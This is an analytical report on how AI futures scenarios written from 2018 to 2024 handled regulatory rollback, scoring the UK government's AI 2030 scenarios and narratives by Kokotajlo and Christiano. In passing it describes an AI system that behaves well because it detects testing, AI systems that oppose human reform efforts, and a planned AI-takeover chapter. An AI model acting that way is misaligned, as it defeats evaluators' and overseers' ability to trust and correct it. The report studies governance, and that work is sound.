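# One-way regulation in AI futures scenarios written from 2018 to 2024, and how it compares with events since 2025

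## What a one-way governance storyline is, and how to recognise one

Between 2018 and 2024, governments, research institutes and individual writers published scenarios of how artificial intelligence (AI) might develop. Many of these scenarios include laws, regulators and international agreements. One claim about them is that AI regulation moves in only one direction, meaning that it gets stricter or stays as weak as it was, and hardly anyone repeals it. The claim is now worth checking because in January 2025 a new US president revoked his predecessor's main order on AI, and the international summits that began as meetings about AI safety have turned towards economic opportunity.

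No published survey seems to record which scenarios include regulatory reversals, so readers have to judge each scenario from its own text. They need definitions precise enough for two readers of the same scenario to reach the same answer.

### What scenarios are for

A scenario is a plausible story about the future, and its authors normally offer it as one of several. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol (2018) reviewed the definitions in the planning literature and found less confusion about the word than people claim. In common usage, scenarios are narratives about the future that deal with external forces and come in sets whose members are meaningful alternatives to one another. A *scenario set* is a group of these contrasting accounts published together for planning.

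Forecasters, by contrast, say which outcome is likely, or how likely each outcome is. In *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the UK's Government Office for Science points out that most forecasting models project past trends forward and assume the system works in a fixed way, so they become less reliable over longer periods as the world changes. Scenario writers start from the possibility that the system itself will change. The office recommends looking at least five years ahead, and generally ten to twenty. It expects no single scenario to come true, though parts of several probably will. In June 2026, the office published a new set of AI scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030*, and said that estimating their likelihood was outside the scope of the work.

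Scenarios and forecasts overlap a little. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) sorts scenarios by the question the user wants answered: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. The first type is close to forecasting, and the paper includes it only because many practitioners use the word "scenario" that way. Scenarios about AI mostly belong to the second type, for a practical reason. Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, argues for scenario planning as a complement to forecasting because the forecasting record on AI is poor. Experts disagree widely, and in a 2019 tournament on AI progress, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus only narrowly beat chance.

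Scenarios are not predictions, so a set that includes nothing like the events of 2025 did not predict wrongly. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) lists mistaking scenarios for predictions among the limitations of the method. But officials use scenario sets to test their plans against each story in turn, and they cannot test a plan against a repeal that appears in none of the stories. A fair test is therefore whether a set left room for a reversal in any of its stories.

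### End states and dated narratives

The word "scenario" can mean either a course of events or the state it leads to. Goeminne and Mutombo recount in *The field of scenarios* that Kahn and Wiener, in 1967, used "scenario" for a course of events with its key decisions and turning points, and "image of the future" for a description of the final state. Later usage merged the two. *An updated scenario typology*, by van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues (2003), gives the handiest way to separate them again, comparing one kind to films and the other to photographs. A film shows the path of development to an end state, while a photograph shows the end state and leaves the viewer to guess at the path.

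Below, a *dated narrative* is a scenario told in sequence, year by year or stage by stage, and an *end-state scenario* is one that describes a single moment. *Mapping archetype scenarios across the three horizons* (2024) calls end-state scenarios legitimate and useful, but asks futurists to pay more attention to how change unfolds and when. Some methods produce end-state scenarios almost automatically. Convergence Analysis defines scenarios as combinations of parameters set to particular values, often with a narrative added. It gives the example of a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 parameters and 47 possible values, which combine into more than 15 million scenarios. One of the parameters is the set of international governance bodies in place when advanced AI is developed. Because it has a single value for a single moment, it could not show that governments had founded a body in 2027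 and closed it in 2029.

The distinction must apply to what a scenario contains about rules, not to the whole text. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked people in EU member states to write stories of about 300 words, with characters and a plot, about how generative AI might harm the news. The stories were set five years in the future. A lot can happen in a story like that while the law stays the same.

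Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, had the language model GPT-4 write stories of harm set in the United States in 2029, then rewrite each one as though a transparency duty from the EU's AI Act had become law. After discarding some pairs that did not fit, they showed 117 pairs to human raters. The two versions of a story are alternatives set at the same date, so they don't show regulation changing over time. The experiment still runs in one direction because it only adds a rule, though the same method could test removing one.

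### What can happen to a rule

A scenario's *governance storyline* is the part that covers laws, regulators, official commitments and international agreements on AI, and how these change over time. It is *monotonic*, or one-way, if the level of governance may rise or stay the same but never falls.

*Tightening* is easy to recognise, and means that rules become more binding, cover more, or are better enforced. *Stagnation* means that rules stay weak or stop developing, without anyone withdrawing them. Political scientists call this gridlock. *Policy dismantling at EU level*, an article on European environmental policy, takes the idea from David Vogel and describes it as a state in which policy is neither expanded nor dismantled.

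*Rollback* is the repeal, suspension, narrowing or postponement of a rule or official commitment that a government had already adopted. IndraStra's *Can European Policies Be Dismantled?* (2016) equates it with policy dismantling and treats it as the opposite of policy expansion. *Erosion* happens when rules stay on paper but their enforcement or effect fades. In *Many faces of dismantling*, Pollex and Lenschow (2019) stress that a policy's impact can change after it has left the legislature, and they look for such changes in the EU's non-legislative acts, where few people would notice them. Lenschow (2020) likewise advises scholars to watch implementing measures and enforcement patterns.

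The last term, *agenda drift*, is for an institution that survives while its stated purpose changes, as when a safety meeting becomes a meeting about investment. (Political scientists mostly call this "conversion" and use "drift" for a rule that stays the same while the world around it changes.) Hacker, Pierson and Thelen wrote in *Drift and conversion* (2015) that scholars of institutions had until recently generally treated them as fixed.

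The boundaries between these terms cause most of the trouble, so here is how some hard cases come out.

- A government renames its AI safety regulator and tells it to promote the national industry. If the regulator keeps its legal powers, this is agenda drift. If it also loses the right to inspect models, there is a rollback as well. A new name with the same purpose and the same powers is no change at all.
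- A parliament passes a law with duties that start in 2026 and later moves the date to 2028. This can look like stagnation, since companies are no freer than they were the day before. It is a rollback, because the parliament had adopted the earlier date and then withdrew it. Had ministers merely talked about a law by 2026 and failed to pass one, that would be stagnation.
- Companies drop a voluntary pledge to test their models before release. If a government had obtained the pledge as part of its policy and now releases the companies from it, that is a rollback. If the pledge stays on the government's website and the companies quietly stop testing, that is erosion. A promise that a company made on its own account was never part of governance, and dropping it changes nothing in the storyline.
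- A law exists and nobody enforces it. If nobody ever did, the storyline is stagnant. Erosion needs an earlier period in which inspectors did their work.

*Dismantling Public Policy* (2012), a book on how governments cut policies back, separates active dismantling from dismantling by default and dismantling by symbolic action. Politicians sometimes announce a repeal for show. If a president in a scenario promises to scrap a law but never does, the promise does not count as a rollback.

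### Scoring a storyline

Labels alone are too subjective, so the state of governance in each storyline is also scored from 0 to 4 at every date the author mentions.

| Score | State of governance at that date |
|---|---|
| 0 | No rules or official commitments on AI |
| 1 | General principles or a strategy, with no specific duties |
| 2 | Specific but voluntary commitments, or an official body without binding powers |
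| 3 | Binding rules that do not yet apply, or that nobody enforces |
| 4 | Binding rules that a regulator enforces |

This report scores each jurisdiction separately and treats international agreements as a jurisdiction of their own. Otherwise, a story in which Europe gets stricter while America repeals its rules would average out to no change. A jurisdiction's storyline is monotonic if none of its scores falls. When the author's wording leaves it unclear whether a score fell, the report counts a fall, so that the test doesn't favour the claim that falls are rare.

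The scale is too coarse to capture some reversals. The postponed law in the second case above scores 3 before and after the postponement, so the scores are monotonic despite the rollback. Erosion shows up only as a move from 4 to 3, because the lower levels do not distinguish rules on paper from rules in practice. Such cases need a written note beside the scores.

Scenarios with only one scored date need their own code, "no path given". Counting them as "no fall" would make the one-way pattern look much stronger than the evidence allows.

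Suppose that governance is at level 1 today and at level 2 in four years, and that it changes by at most one level a year. There are 16 possible paths. Four have one rise and three years without change, and 12 have two rises, one fall and one year without change. A path with three rises would need two falls to end at level 2, which would take five years.

| Order of the changes | Example, from year 0 to year 4 | Number of paths |
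|---|---|---|
| One rise | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 4 |
| Rise, rise, fall | 1, 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 |
| Rise, fall, rise | 1, 2, 2, 1, 2 | 4 |
| Fall, rise, rise | 1, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 4 |

Four paths never fall and twelve fall once. Those twelve include quite different political histories. In one, a government goes too far and retreats part of the way. In another, it withdraws a rule and then restores it, and in a third, it scraps its existing rules and starts again. A reader who knows only the end state cannot tell which path the author had in mind, if any.

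The sixteen paths need not be equally likely, so the fact that twelve of them contain a fall does not make the chance of a fall 75%. In most years, rules probably don't change. Suppose that each year, independently of the others, the level stays the same with probability 0.8, rises with probability 0.15 and falls with probability 0.05. Then a history that ends at level 2 has only about a 3% chance of containing a fall. A reader who looks at the photograph and imagines a smooth climb may well be making a sensible guess, but the author should get neither credit nor blame for the reader's guess.

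Dated narratives can also hide falls if the dates are far apart. If we look at the same sixteen paths only in years 0, 2 and 4, twelve seem never to fall, but eight of those twelve do fall between those years. "No fall" therefore always means no fall among the dates the author mentions.

If a scenario ends with less regulation than it starts with, regulation must have fallen at some point, even if the author never describes it. For example, the EU's AI Act was already law in late 2024, so a scenario written then that pictured a Europe without any AI law in 2035 implies a rollback. Such a scenario is still labelled "no path given", with a note that the net change was downward.

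The monotonic storyline closely resembles what scenario theorists call a trend scenario. Van Notten and colleagues distinguish trend scenarios, which follow a linear trajectory, from peripheral scenarios, in which the path breaks off or changes course. They also cite Peter Schwartz's warning about the "unbroken line", which leaves out the resistance that a development tends to provoke. Scenario work can include institutional reversals. VISIONS, a project on the future of Europe that ran from 1998 to 2001, included the failure of European integration among its breaks in trend, although the project team presented these breaks alongside the scenarios to stimulate the imagination.

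### Why rules seemed to be accumulating before 2025

People writing about AI governance in these years could see the number of rules growing. In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted principles for trustworthy AI. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, told developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Two days later the United Kingdom opened the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The legal texts that researchers used changed too. In 2023 Kieslich and colleagues asked respondents about the transparency duties in Article 52 of a draft of the AI Act. A year later Barnett and colleagues could give GPT-4 the final text, where those duties were in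 Article 50.

Research on other kinds of regulation gave little reason to expect a reversal. The study of EU environmental policy mentioned above found no significant dismantling between 1992 and 2016, partly because early attempts were symbolic. But that finding is a weaker guide to AI policy than it seems, because EU environmental rules are mostly legislation, which several institutions must agree to undo, while a president can revoke an American executive order alone. The steps taken from 2019 to 2024 all moved towards more regulation, but some were far easier to undo than others, and a careful scenario writer could have known that at the time.

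### Which works count

The sample includes works that meet three conditions. They were published between 2018 and 2024, so they could not reflect the policy changes of 2025. AI is their subject or is central to the future they describe. They also contain something about rules, even if only a sentence on a regulator or a failed treaty, because otherwise there is no governance storyline to score. The sample excludes exercises whose text is not publicly available, because someone else's summary is a poor guide to whether a rule was dropped along the way.

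The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025) is a borderline case. It is dated January 2024 and grew out of work for the Bletchley summit, but the government released it only in April 2025. It is included because the test is what its writers could have known when they wrote it, and the same test excludes its 2026 successor.

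## Scenario sets from governments and international bodies

I discuss official scenario sets separately because their readers are often the people who write the rules. The main example is the UK set counted above as a borderline inclusion, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science). We can't infer from this one set how other governments, or international bodies such as the OECD, treated regulation in theirs. But GO-Science published its method in detail, so we can follow regulation through the design and see where it dropped out.

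GO-Science consulted experts between April and September 2023, and a short version of the scenarios appeared that October in the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), in time for the Bletchley Park summit. The full version has January 2024 on its cover, although the Government Office for Science calls it "the April 2024 report" in its 2026 revision. It went online only on 28 April 2025, according to the update log of the UK government's summit discussion paper (2023). That was three months after the new US president had revoked his predecessor's order, but the late release doesn't mean that the writers knew about the revocation. Nothing suggests that anyone revised the text before it was released, and it still describes the EU's AI Act as a proposal, eight months after the Act had entered into force.

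### How GO-Science built the scenarios

GO-Science combined expert workshops with general morphological analysis, a technique for working out which values of several variables can plausibly occur together. Over 70 experts from industry, academia and government contributed. The acknowledgements list 29 outside experts. Most are AI researchers, engineers or clinicians, and one is a professor of law.

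The team began with 27 smaller uncertainties and grouped them into five *critical uncertainties*, meaning factors that matter a great deal and are hard to predict:

- how capable AI systems become
- who owns them and can get access to them
- how safe they are
- how much people use them, and for what
- the geopolitical context

For each of the five factors, the team set two extreme outcomes for 2030, such as tight control of AI by big companies or open access for everyone. GO-Science calls this "unrealistically binary", but it limits the combinations to 32 possible worlds.

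The team then checked the 40 possible pairs of outcomes from different factors and rejected those that did not fit together. Each rejected pair ruled out the eight of the 32 worlds that contained it. Thirteen worlds remained. Experts voted on these, and GO-Science kept five that it considered "sufficiently diverse and interesting". The team wrote the narratives and replaced the two extremes with positions from 1 to 5 only after this selection.

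This scheme includes regulation only as part of the geopolitical factor. At the cooperative extreme, countries "align regulations", and at the other they "take regulations in different directions". The second description would fit a world in which the EU tightens its rules while the US repeals its own, but it would also fit one in which both tighten their rules in incompatible ways. The factor measures how much countries agree, so it doesn't show whether any one country has become stricter or laxer.

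In the October 2023 version, the UK government came closer to treating regulation as a variable. It listed "the impact of any future regulations" among the uncertainties that would determine who controls AI, and agreement about the need for regulation among the geopolitical uncertainties. The full version's table of smaller uncertainties has an entry for international cooperation on AI but none for regulation.

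GO-Science encountered this gap when it commissioned workshops in which 32 members of the public discussed the scenarios. It wanted participants to be able to talk about laws, so it broadened one of the five factors into "constraints", which included stricter regulation and stronger laws. The office says the discussion "would not have been possible" with the original critical uncertainties.

The experts' judgements about which outcomes fit together also assume that regulation moves forwards, even if slowly. They thought highly capable AI would probably be less safe, partly because "safety and regulations tend to lag behind capability". This view is reasonable, and much of the history of technology supports it. But people who think of regulation mainly as something that arrives too late will worry about the years before it arrives, and may not ask whether it will last.

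The starting position also included little American regulation. The only American entry in the evidence chapter's table of AI rules and pledges is the White House's AI Bill of Rights, a list of non-binding principles. The surrounding text adds the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made to the US government. The table leaves out President Biden's executive order, the most important American rule on AI, although the same chapter describes the slightly later Bletchley summit. Most of the expert work was finished before the order was issued, but the omission means that readers of the table would not have known there was a major American rule that could be revoked.

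### The five governance storylines

| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Global cooperation (1 = low, 5 = high) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source developers have released powerful autonomous systems, which criminals and terrorists also use | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Companies replace workers with capable but specialised systems, and the public protests | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Many suppliers in many countries sell moderately capable systems, and fraud and espionage are widespread | 2 |
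| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A big company has launched what it calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most mental tasks | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | Progress has been slower than investors hoped, and most people are indifferent | 3 |

Cooperation never scores above the middle of the scale in any of the five scenarios. Governments signed a joint declaration at Bletchley Park in 2023, but experts told GO-Science that cooperation was already relatively low that year, so a score of 1 in 2030 could mean no change rather than a collapse. It also means that international agreements have little room to weaken in any of the scenarios.

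GO-Science deliberately left future British policy out of all five scenarios so that officials could add their own policies and see what happened. GO-Science itself calls it "implausible" that the government would do nothing before 2030. Counting the omission as stagnation in five scenarios would overstate the evidence that scenario writers imagined regulation standing still, so this report classes the UK's own rules as fixed by design and doesn't score them. Only foreign governments and international agreements can be scored.

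**Unpredictable Advanced AI.** In the mid-2020s, big technology companies watch for misuse and adjust their models to follow emerging standards of good practice. Late in the decade, open-source developers release far more powerful systems with few safeguards. The companies' precautions then matter much less, because attackers can use those systems instead. This looks a bit like erosion, but the precautions were the companies' own, and no government had adopted them as policy. Conflicts between groups of countries make cooperation difficult, but the scenario describes no agreement that ended because of them. The code is "no path given" because the scenario doesn't give a level of governance at any date.

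**AI Disrupts the Workforce** comes closest to describing a rollback of any scenario in the set, though only in about two sentences. Heavily regulated sectors such as construction have been slow to automate, and they call for the UK to change its regulations as other countries change theirs.

The scenario gives no details of how the foreign rules changed. Presumably governments loosened them, since British firms would be unlikely to campaign for stricter ones. The rules may also be ordinary building regulations that happened to keep robots off construction sites, rather than rules on AI. I'm inclined to leave out such a vague case, but doubtful wording counts as a fall under the scoring rule, so I've counted it as one. In Britain, industry demands a change but no government makes one.

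In the same scenario, people voice fewer concerns about existential risk from AGI by 2030 than they did in the early 2020s, because the leading systems are specialised and the public is worried about jobs. This small change in public conversation is not agenda drift as defined above, because no institution's purpose changes.

In the **AI "Wild West"** scenario, the authorities cannot keep up with the amount of AI-enabled crime, and they struggle to hold criminals to account across borders. A fraud law protects fewer people if the police can follow up only a fraction of cases, which might suggest erosion, but the police are still enforcing the law, and the scenario includes no AI law whose enforcement has lapsed. Internationally, the scenario is a clear case of stagnation, because governments are so busy with the immediate crisis that they fail to agree on anything for the long term. Even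 if the democracies settled on an approach, they would still disagree with the authoritarian states.

**Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge** has the most developed path. Throughout the 2020s, governments and leading companies declare that they want to work together on safe AI, and they make some progress. When the supposed AGI arrives, it passes the "agreed checks and guardrails". Elsewhere GO-Science describes checks of this kind as agreed between government and the leading AI companies, so they score 2 as specific, apparently voluntary commitments. The international storyline starts at 1 with declarations of intent, rises to 2 and stays there because governments fail to agree on what to do about the new generation of systems.

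The scores do not reflect that evaluators can no longer tell whether the system behaves well because it is safe or because it has detected that it is being tested. The checks remain in force, but passing them means less than it used to. This is erosion, because the rules have less effect, but the scale cannot record it at level 2. It is also an example of what political scientists call drift, because no government has weakened the rules and the test has become less informative as the technology has advanced.

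In **AI Disappoints**, governments become more willing to work together late in the decade, as climate change gets worse and some of the harms from AI become serious enough to act on. After several well-known cases of misuse, the public calls for better regulation. The international score stays at 1 because governments have not yet made a commitment, with a hint that it may rise in the 2030s. In the policy notes that follow the story, GO-Science warns that slow progress might lead policymakers to give AI less priority. Rules could erode that way, but no government in the story lets it happen.

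| Scenario | Other countries' rules | International agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | No path given | No path given |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Possible rollback, counted as a fall | No path given |
| AI "Wild West" | No path given | Stagnation |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | No path given | Rises from 1 to 2, then level, with erosion |
| AI Disappoints | No path given | Stays at 1, may rise after 2030 |

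Six of the ten storylines in this table have no path. Only one of the other four contains a fall, and that fall results from a tie-breaking rule. No named government withdraws a named rule in any of the five scenarios. This is consistent with the claim that regulation only rises or stays level, but only three storylines support it. The main finding is that the set contains very little about how rules change.

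### Turning points and U-turns

GO-Science gave each scenario a list of "key turning points in 2025" to show how that world came about. None of the fifteen turning points is a law, a court ruling or a change of government. They include a shortage of advanced chips, a shortage of data centres, inflation that lasts longer than expected, a medical breakthrough made with AI and a crash in AI investment. In one scenario, criminals start selling add-ons for open-source models that are very good at phishing.

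The choice of 2025, the year in which American policy did change course, was partly bad luck. But when the scenarios were written, a new US presidential term was already due to begin that January. Including a change of course after the inauguration in one of the five stories would not have required guessing who would win.

The omission is more striking because investors, consumers and engineers all change their minds in these scenarios, while governments mostly fail to reach a decision. In AI Disappoints, investors pull out of AI and AI researchers "despair at this rapid U-turn". AI products then lose their appeal, but by 2030 better ones are quietly spreading again. In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, public opinion swings in favour of AI after the medical breakthrough, and the scenario raises the possibility that fear of catastrophe might cause a U-turn in its use. The paper also raises the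 concern that it may become hard to "roll back" the release of a dangerous model.

The scenario documents also mention reasons a government might want to loosen its rules, and these could have supplied the motives for a deregulation scenario. The policy notes to Unpredictable Advanced AI warn that limits on open-source development could slow innovation. The notes to AI Disrupts the Workforce point out that slowing automation would reduce productivity, and those to the "Wild West" scenario say that regulation can protect established companies from new competitors. The October 2023 paper says that the owners of a few dominant models could gain disproportionate influence over their own regulation.

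### Outside the main scenarios

GO-Science also describes ten wildcards, two for each critical uncertainty. These are radical events that it considered possible but unlikely by 2030, and policymakers can use them as shocks to test their plans. The relevant one is "Global dissonance", in which countries compete fiercely, introduce export controls and try to build their own chips and supply chains. Malicious use rises, and "safety and sustainability are disregarded" while everyone concentrates on making AI more capable.

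The wildcard does not specify who disregards safety, or whether anyone had promised to respect it. If governments drop commitments they have made, this is a rollback. If they formally keep the commitments but ignore them, it is erosion, and if only companies stop caring, governance hasn't changed. The export controls are new rules, so governance increases in that part of the storyline. Under the rule for doubtful wording, the wildcard counts as a fall, the second in the publication. However, it is only three sentences long and appears among the unlikely events, so a policy team that works only through the five main scenarios will not see it.

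GO-Science also offers a general method for thinking about shocks, with three prompts. One of them fits a policy reversal well: "Things we expect to continue, but what if they do not?" GO-Science's example is the expectation that the big technology companies will stay at or near the front of the field. A team could equally have applied the prompt to an American president's order or the safety focus of the summits. For surprises in governance, GO-Science suggests imagining that the whole world comes to support industry safety standards, which would be a surprise toward stricter governance.

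The evidence chapter includes a real precedent for reversing an international commitment. GO-Science says that countries which cooperate on one issue may find it easier to cooperate on another, citing the Paris Agreement on climate change. It notes that the participation of major countries is essential to the treaty, and that the United States briefly left in 2020 and rejoined in 2021. Both decisions followed a change of president.

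The AI storylines draw on climate policy for the idea that cooperation spreads from one issue to another, but none uses the fact that a country had withdrawn from climate cooperation and later returned. In AI Disappoints, worsening climate change makes governments more willing to cooperate in general, and the storyline leaves open whether this might speed up action on AI. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, cooperation is weak on both climate and AI.

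The public workshops gave one more hint that regulation might be loosened. Participants generally put safety first, and some thought AI Disappoints would be an ideal future because it combined high safety with high constraints. Others felt that, with such weak AI, constraints and safety could be relaxed somewhat to get more benefit from it. They may have meant access to data and computing power, since "constraints" covered those as well as laws. Even so, nobody suggested having less regulation until a version of the exercise included it and 32 members of the public discussed it in two workshops.

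### Does the policy-off design explain the omission?

GO-Science wrote the scenarios "policy off", leaving out any future UK government policies, which explains much of this. Officials can then test a policy, such as a new licensing scheme for AI developers, by asking whether it would succeed in each of the five worlds. If one of those worlds already contained a licensing scheme, they could not tell what their own added. Repealing British rules is also a UK government policy, so leaving it out is consistent with the design.

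I think this is a sufficient defence of the British storylines. It also explains why their worlds are so bleak. Most of the experts believed a good outcome would require government action, so by ruling out new British action, GO-Science also ruled out largely favourable scenarios.

Whether the scenarios could have included a reversal by a foreign government depends on what GO-Science excluded, which it describes inconsistently. In one place it says that the scenarios omit potential policies "from the UK government". In another it says that it avoided imagining "any new regulations", and the October 2023 paper refers to "new government interventions" without saying whose. If the exclusion covered only British policy, the scenarios could have included a reversal in Washington. If it covered new interventions by any government, a repeal arguably counts as one and was excluded too.

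The scenarios could evidently include what foreign governments do. Other countries change their regulations in AI Disrupts the Workforce, governments around the world promise to cooperate on safety in Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, and states impose export controls in the "Global dissonance" wildcard. The purpose of the design also supports this reading, because British officials can't decide American policy and have to plan around it, as they do with the supply of chips.

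Of the other defences for omitting a repeal, I find the timing of the Biden order the most persuasive. For most of 2023 the United States had only principles and voluntary commitments on AI, so an American rollback would have looked like a small event. GO-Science also kept the narratives short on purpose and covered only the most notable differences between them, but a repeal would have needed only a sentence, and the narratives do mention that hospitality jobs are popular among young people. GO-Science worked fast, too, and admits that it may have missed some evidence. That explains a lot, although it consulted experts for about six months and published the full version after that.

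To see why the omission matters, suppose a British plan depends on the safety tests that American developers had to report under the Biden order. A team following GO-Science's instructions would ask how the plan fares in each scenario.

- In Unpredictable Advanced AI, the most dangerous systems come from open-source developers, whose tests nobody may be reporting.
- In AI Disrupts the Workforce, the reports arrive and the systems pass, but the harm comes from unemployment.
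- In the "Wild West", many suppliers are in authoritarian states and report nothing to Washington.
- In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, the reports arrive and nobody knows whether to believe them.
- In AI Disappoints, the plan works tolerably well, if ministers are still interested.

The exercise is useful because the team has found four serious weaknesses, and fixing them all would improve an official's plan. But she would still not have considered what happens if Washington stops requiring the reports, which is how the duty ended in January 2025. The Government Office for Science says that departments have used the scenario set widely. When it published its revision in June 2026, it gave "dramatic shifts in geopolitics" as one of the reasons.

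### What a picture of 2030 can show

The UK scenarios trace, in rough outline, how technology and markets change through the early, middle and late 2020s, with turning points in 2025. A reader can follow events from a chip shortage to a breakthrough in open-source AI. For rules, the scenarios mostly describe only the state of governance in 2030. The exceptions are the slow progress in "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" and the late goodwill in "AI Disappoints".

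A scenario that describes the world at a single date can show weak rules in enough detail for officials to prepare for them, but it misses a rule that a government withdraws and then restores before that date. For example, a scenario written in 2019 about 2022 could have correctly placed the United States in the Paris Agreement but missed its withdrawal.

Planners sometimes need to know how rules have changed over time, as well as which conditions they will face. A policy that depends on another country's rule has to survive every year between its launch and 2030, and a two-year gap in that rule could be enough to end it. The history also affects expectations. If a government has withdrawn from an agreement once, its partners will be more cautious about relying on it after it returns, even though the legal position looks the same as before. For some purposes, planners can do without the history.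 A police force swamped by AI-assisted fraud has the same amount of work whether foreign governments repealed their rules on AI or never had any.

GO-Science does provide a tool for thinking about the years in between, called backcasting. A team chooses a future it wants and works backwards, filling in a table with columns for now, next year, 2025, 2027 and 2030. The table could show a government adopting a rule in 2025 and dropping it by 2027. However, the team fills in what needs to happen at each date to reach the desired future, so it has no reason to include the repeal of a rule which that future depends on. The finished table will therefore tend to show rules being added but not repealed.

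The office also mentions using the same tool to start from a future that a team wants to avoid and look for warning signs on the way there. That version would suit reversals much better, because a team working backwards from "Global dissonance" would have to decide which governments had stopped caring about safety, in which year, and what they had done with the rules they already had.

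## Narratives by individual authors

Three well-known narratives about AI describe events in sequence, so they could show a parliament passing a law and later repealing it. Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described how people might gradually lose control of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like*, wrote a history of 2022 to 2026 in advance. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, predicted that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI by 2027 or 2028.

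No government repeals a rule on AI in any of these narratives. The three authors disagree about what happens to the rules, and it is hard to say whether regulation gets stricter at all in Aschenbrenner's narrative.

### A patchwork by 2026

Kokotajlo wrote his story for a workshop on vignettes, which are short, concrete accounts of how AI might develop. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on. He chose this method because "most stories are written backwards", from an ending the author has already picked.

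In Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, rules on AI first appear in 2024, when the United States and China are using export controls and tariffs to fight over computer chips. That year, companies, political campaigns and foreign governments are also using language models to persuade people on a large scale. A bipartisan movement forms against this. Russia tries to split the movement by setting people who fear censorship against people who fear Russian interference, though Kokotajlo thinks American politics would have split it anyway.

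In the scenario, various countries have regulations against AI propaganda by 2026, but these are "patchwork" and "often poorly enforced". One might cover Facebook but not the New York Times, or advertisers but not political campaigns. The US and many other Western governments are "gears-locked", because their politicians are products of the same distorted public debate. Public alarm about AI propaganda therefore leads to some rules, but the propaganda also damages the politics needed for better ones.

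This is the easiest of the three narratives to score on the 0–4 scale, because it has dates.

| Date | What Kokotajlo writes about rules | United States | Countries with propaganda rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Starting point: the real world | 1 | 1 |
| 2022 and 2023 | Nothing | – | – |
| 2024 | Export controls and tariffs on chips | 4 | – |
| 2025 | Nothing | – | – |
| 2026 | Patchy rules on AI propaganda, and a US government that is stuck | – | 3 or 4 |

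The starting score is 1 because the OECD had adopted its principles and the EU's AI Act was only a proposal. The American score for 2024 is 4 because export controls on chips are binding and officials enforce them. These controls count here as rules on AI, as do the export controls in GO-Science's "Global dissonance" wildcard.

The propaganda rules are harder to score. "Often poorly enforced" suggests that some countries enforce them a little, which would be a 4, and that others don't enforce them, which would be a 3. Either score is a rise from 1, so the choice doesn't affect the result. The poor enforcement is not erosion, because Kokotajlo describes no earlier period of better enforcement.

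The last American score is blank because he doesn't return to the export controls in 2026. A deadlock in Congress would not justify carrying the 4 forward, because a president's officials can loosen these controls without a new law. Scores rise in both storylines, but each has only two scored dates.

Other things in the story rise and fall. Excitement about AI peaks in 2023, fades in 2024 and returns in 2026. The chip shortage eases and then comes back. In GO-Science's scenarios, too, investors change their minds but governments do not.

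In one of two later reflections on the story, a comment added after ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo explained that it stops at 2026 because AI takes over in his unfinished draft of 2027, and he found that difficult to write. The missing chapter would have been very important for governance, because human laws would have little effect after an AI takeover.

The second time, Clara Collier (2026) went through the story with Kokotajlo year by year in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. American chip restrictions began in 2022, two years earlier than in his story. Scott Alexander had already pointed this out in *Introducing AI 2027*, his announcement of the longer scenario that he and Kokotajlo published in 2025. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed" on propaganda, although he remains unsure how large the real effect is.

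He attributes the miss to a political change among technology companies. In 2021, many of them were using their moderation policies to influence public debate, and he assumed they would do more of this with better AI. Then "it became uncool for tech companies to do that", and some of them switched to supporting Donald Trump. This doesn't count as a rollback of regulation, because the companies set the policies themselves. But the part of the story that gave governments a reason to regulate depended on a political trend that later reversed.

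### Rules that stop working

*What failure looks like* has stages but no dates. Christiano assumes that researchers fail to solve *intent alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. Machine learning works by trying many strategies and keeping those that score well. He argues that it therefore makes people much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, than goals that are not, such as preventing crime.

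Christiano expects companies' pursuit of profit to eventually mean, among other things, "capturing regulators", so that they serve the industry they are supposed to supervise. In his scenario, police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures, and legislators pass laws that look as if they solve problems.

Regulation works at first. People notice that a metric has gone wrong, improve it and impose "ad-hoc restrictions" against manipulation and abuse. Later, the economy becomes too complicated for people to do this unaided, so they hand the job to automated systems, which again pursue something easy to measure. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing their own simple targets oppose large attempts at reform.

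Christiano's story is almost entirely one of erosion. In it, "there may not be any discrete point" at which people agree that things have gone wrong, whereas a repeal happens on a particular day and can be traced to a particular politician. He also describes leaders who keep their "nominal authority" over armies and bureaucracies that no longer obey them.

Anyone who monitors regulation by counting the laws in force would notice a repeal within days but could miss Christiano's kind of failure. A repeal is also easier to reverse, at least in principle, because the next parliament can pass the law again, whereas with a captured regulator, passing it again would achieve nothing.

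The early restrictions score 4 on the scale if governments impose and enforce them, and the later ones score 3. Christiano doesn't say who imposes the restrictions, and companies could do so on their own. Under the rule for doubtful wording, the storyline still counts as a fall, the only one in the three narratives.

He comes close to describing a rollback once. He writes that some states "may really put on the brakes" and then fall behind economically and militarily. He doesn't say that they later loosen their rules to catch up, though that would be the obvious next step. They might equally keep their rules and become poor and weak, so the passage doesn't count as a rollback.

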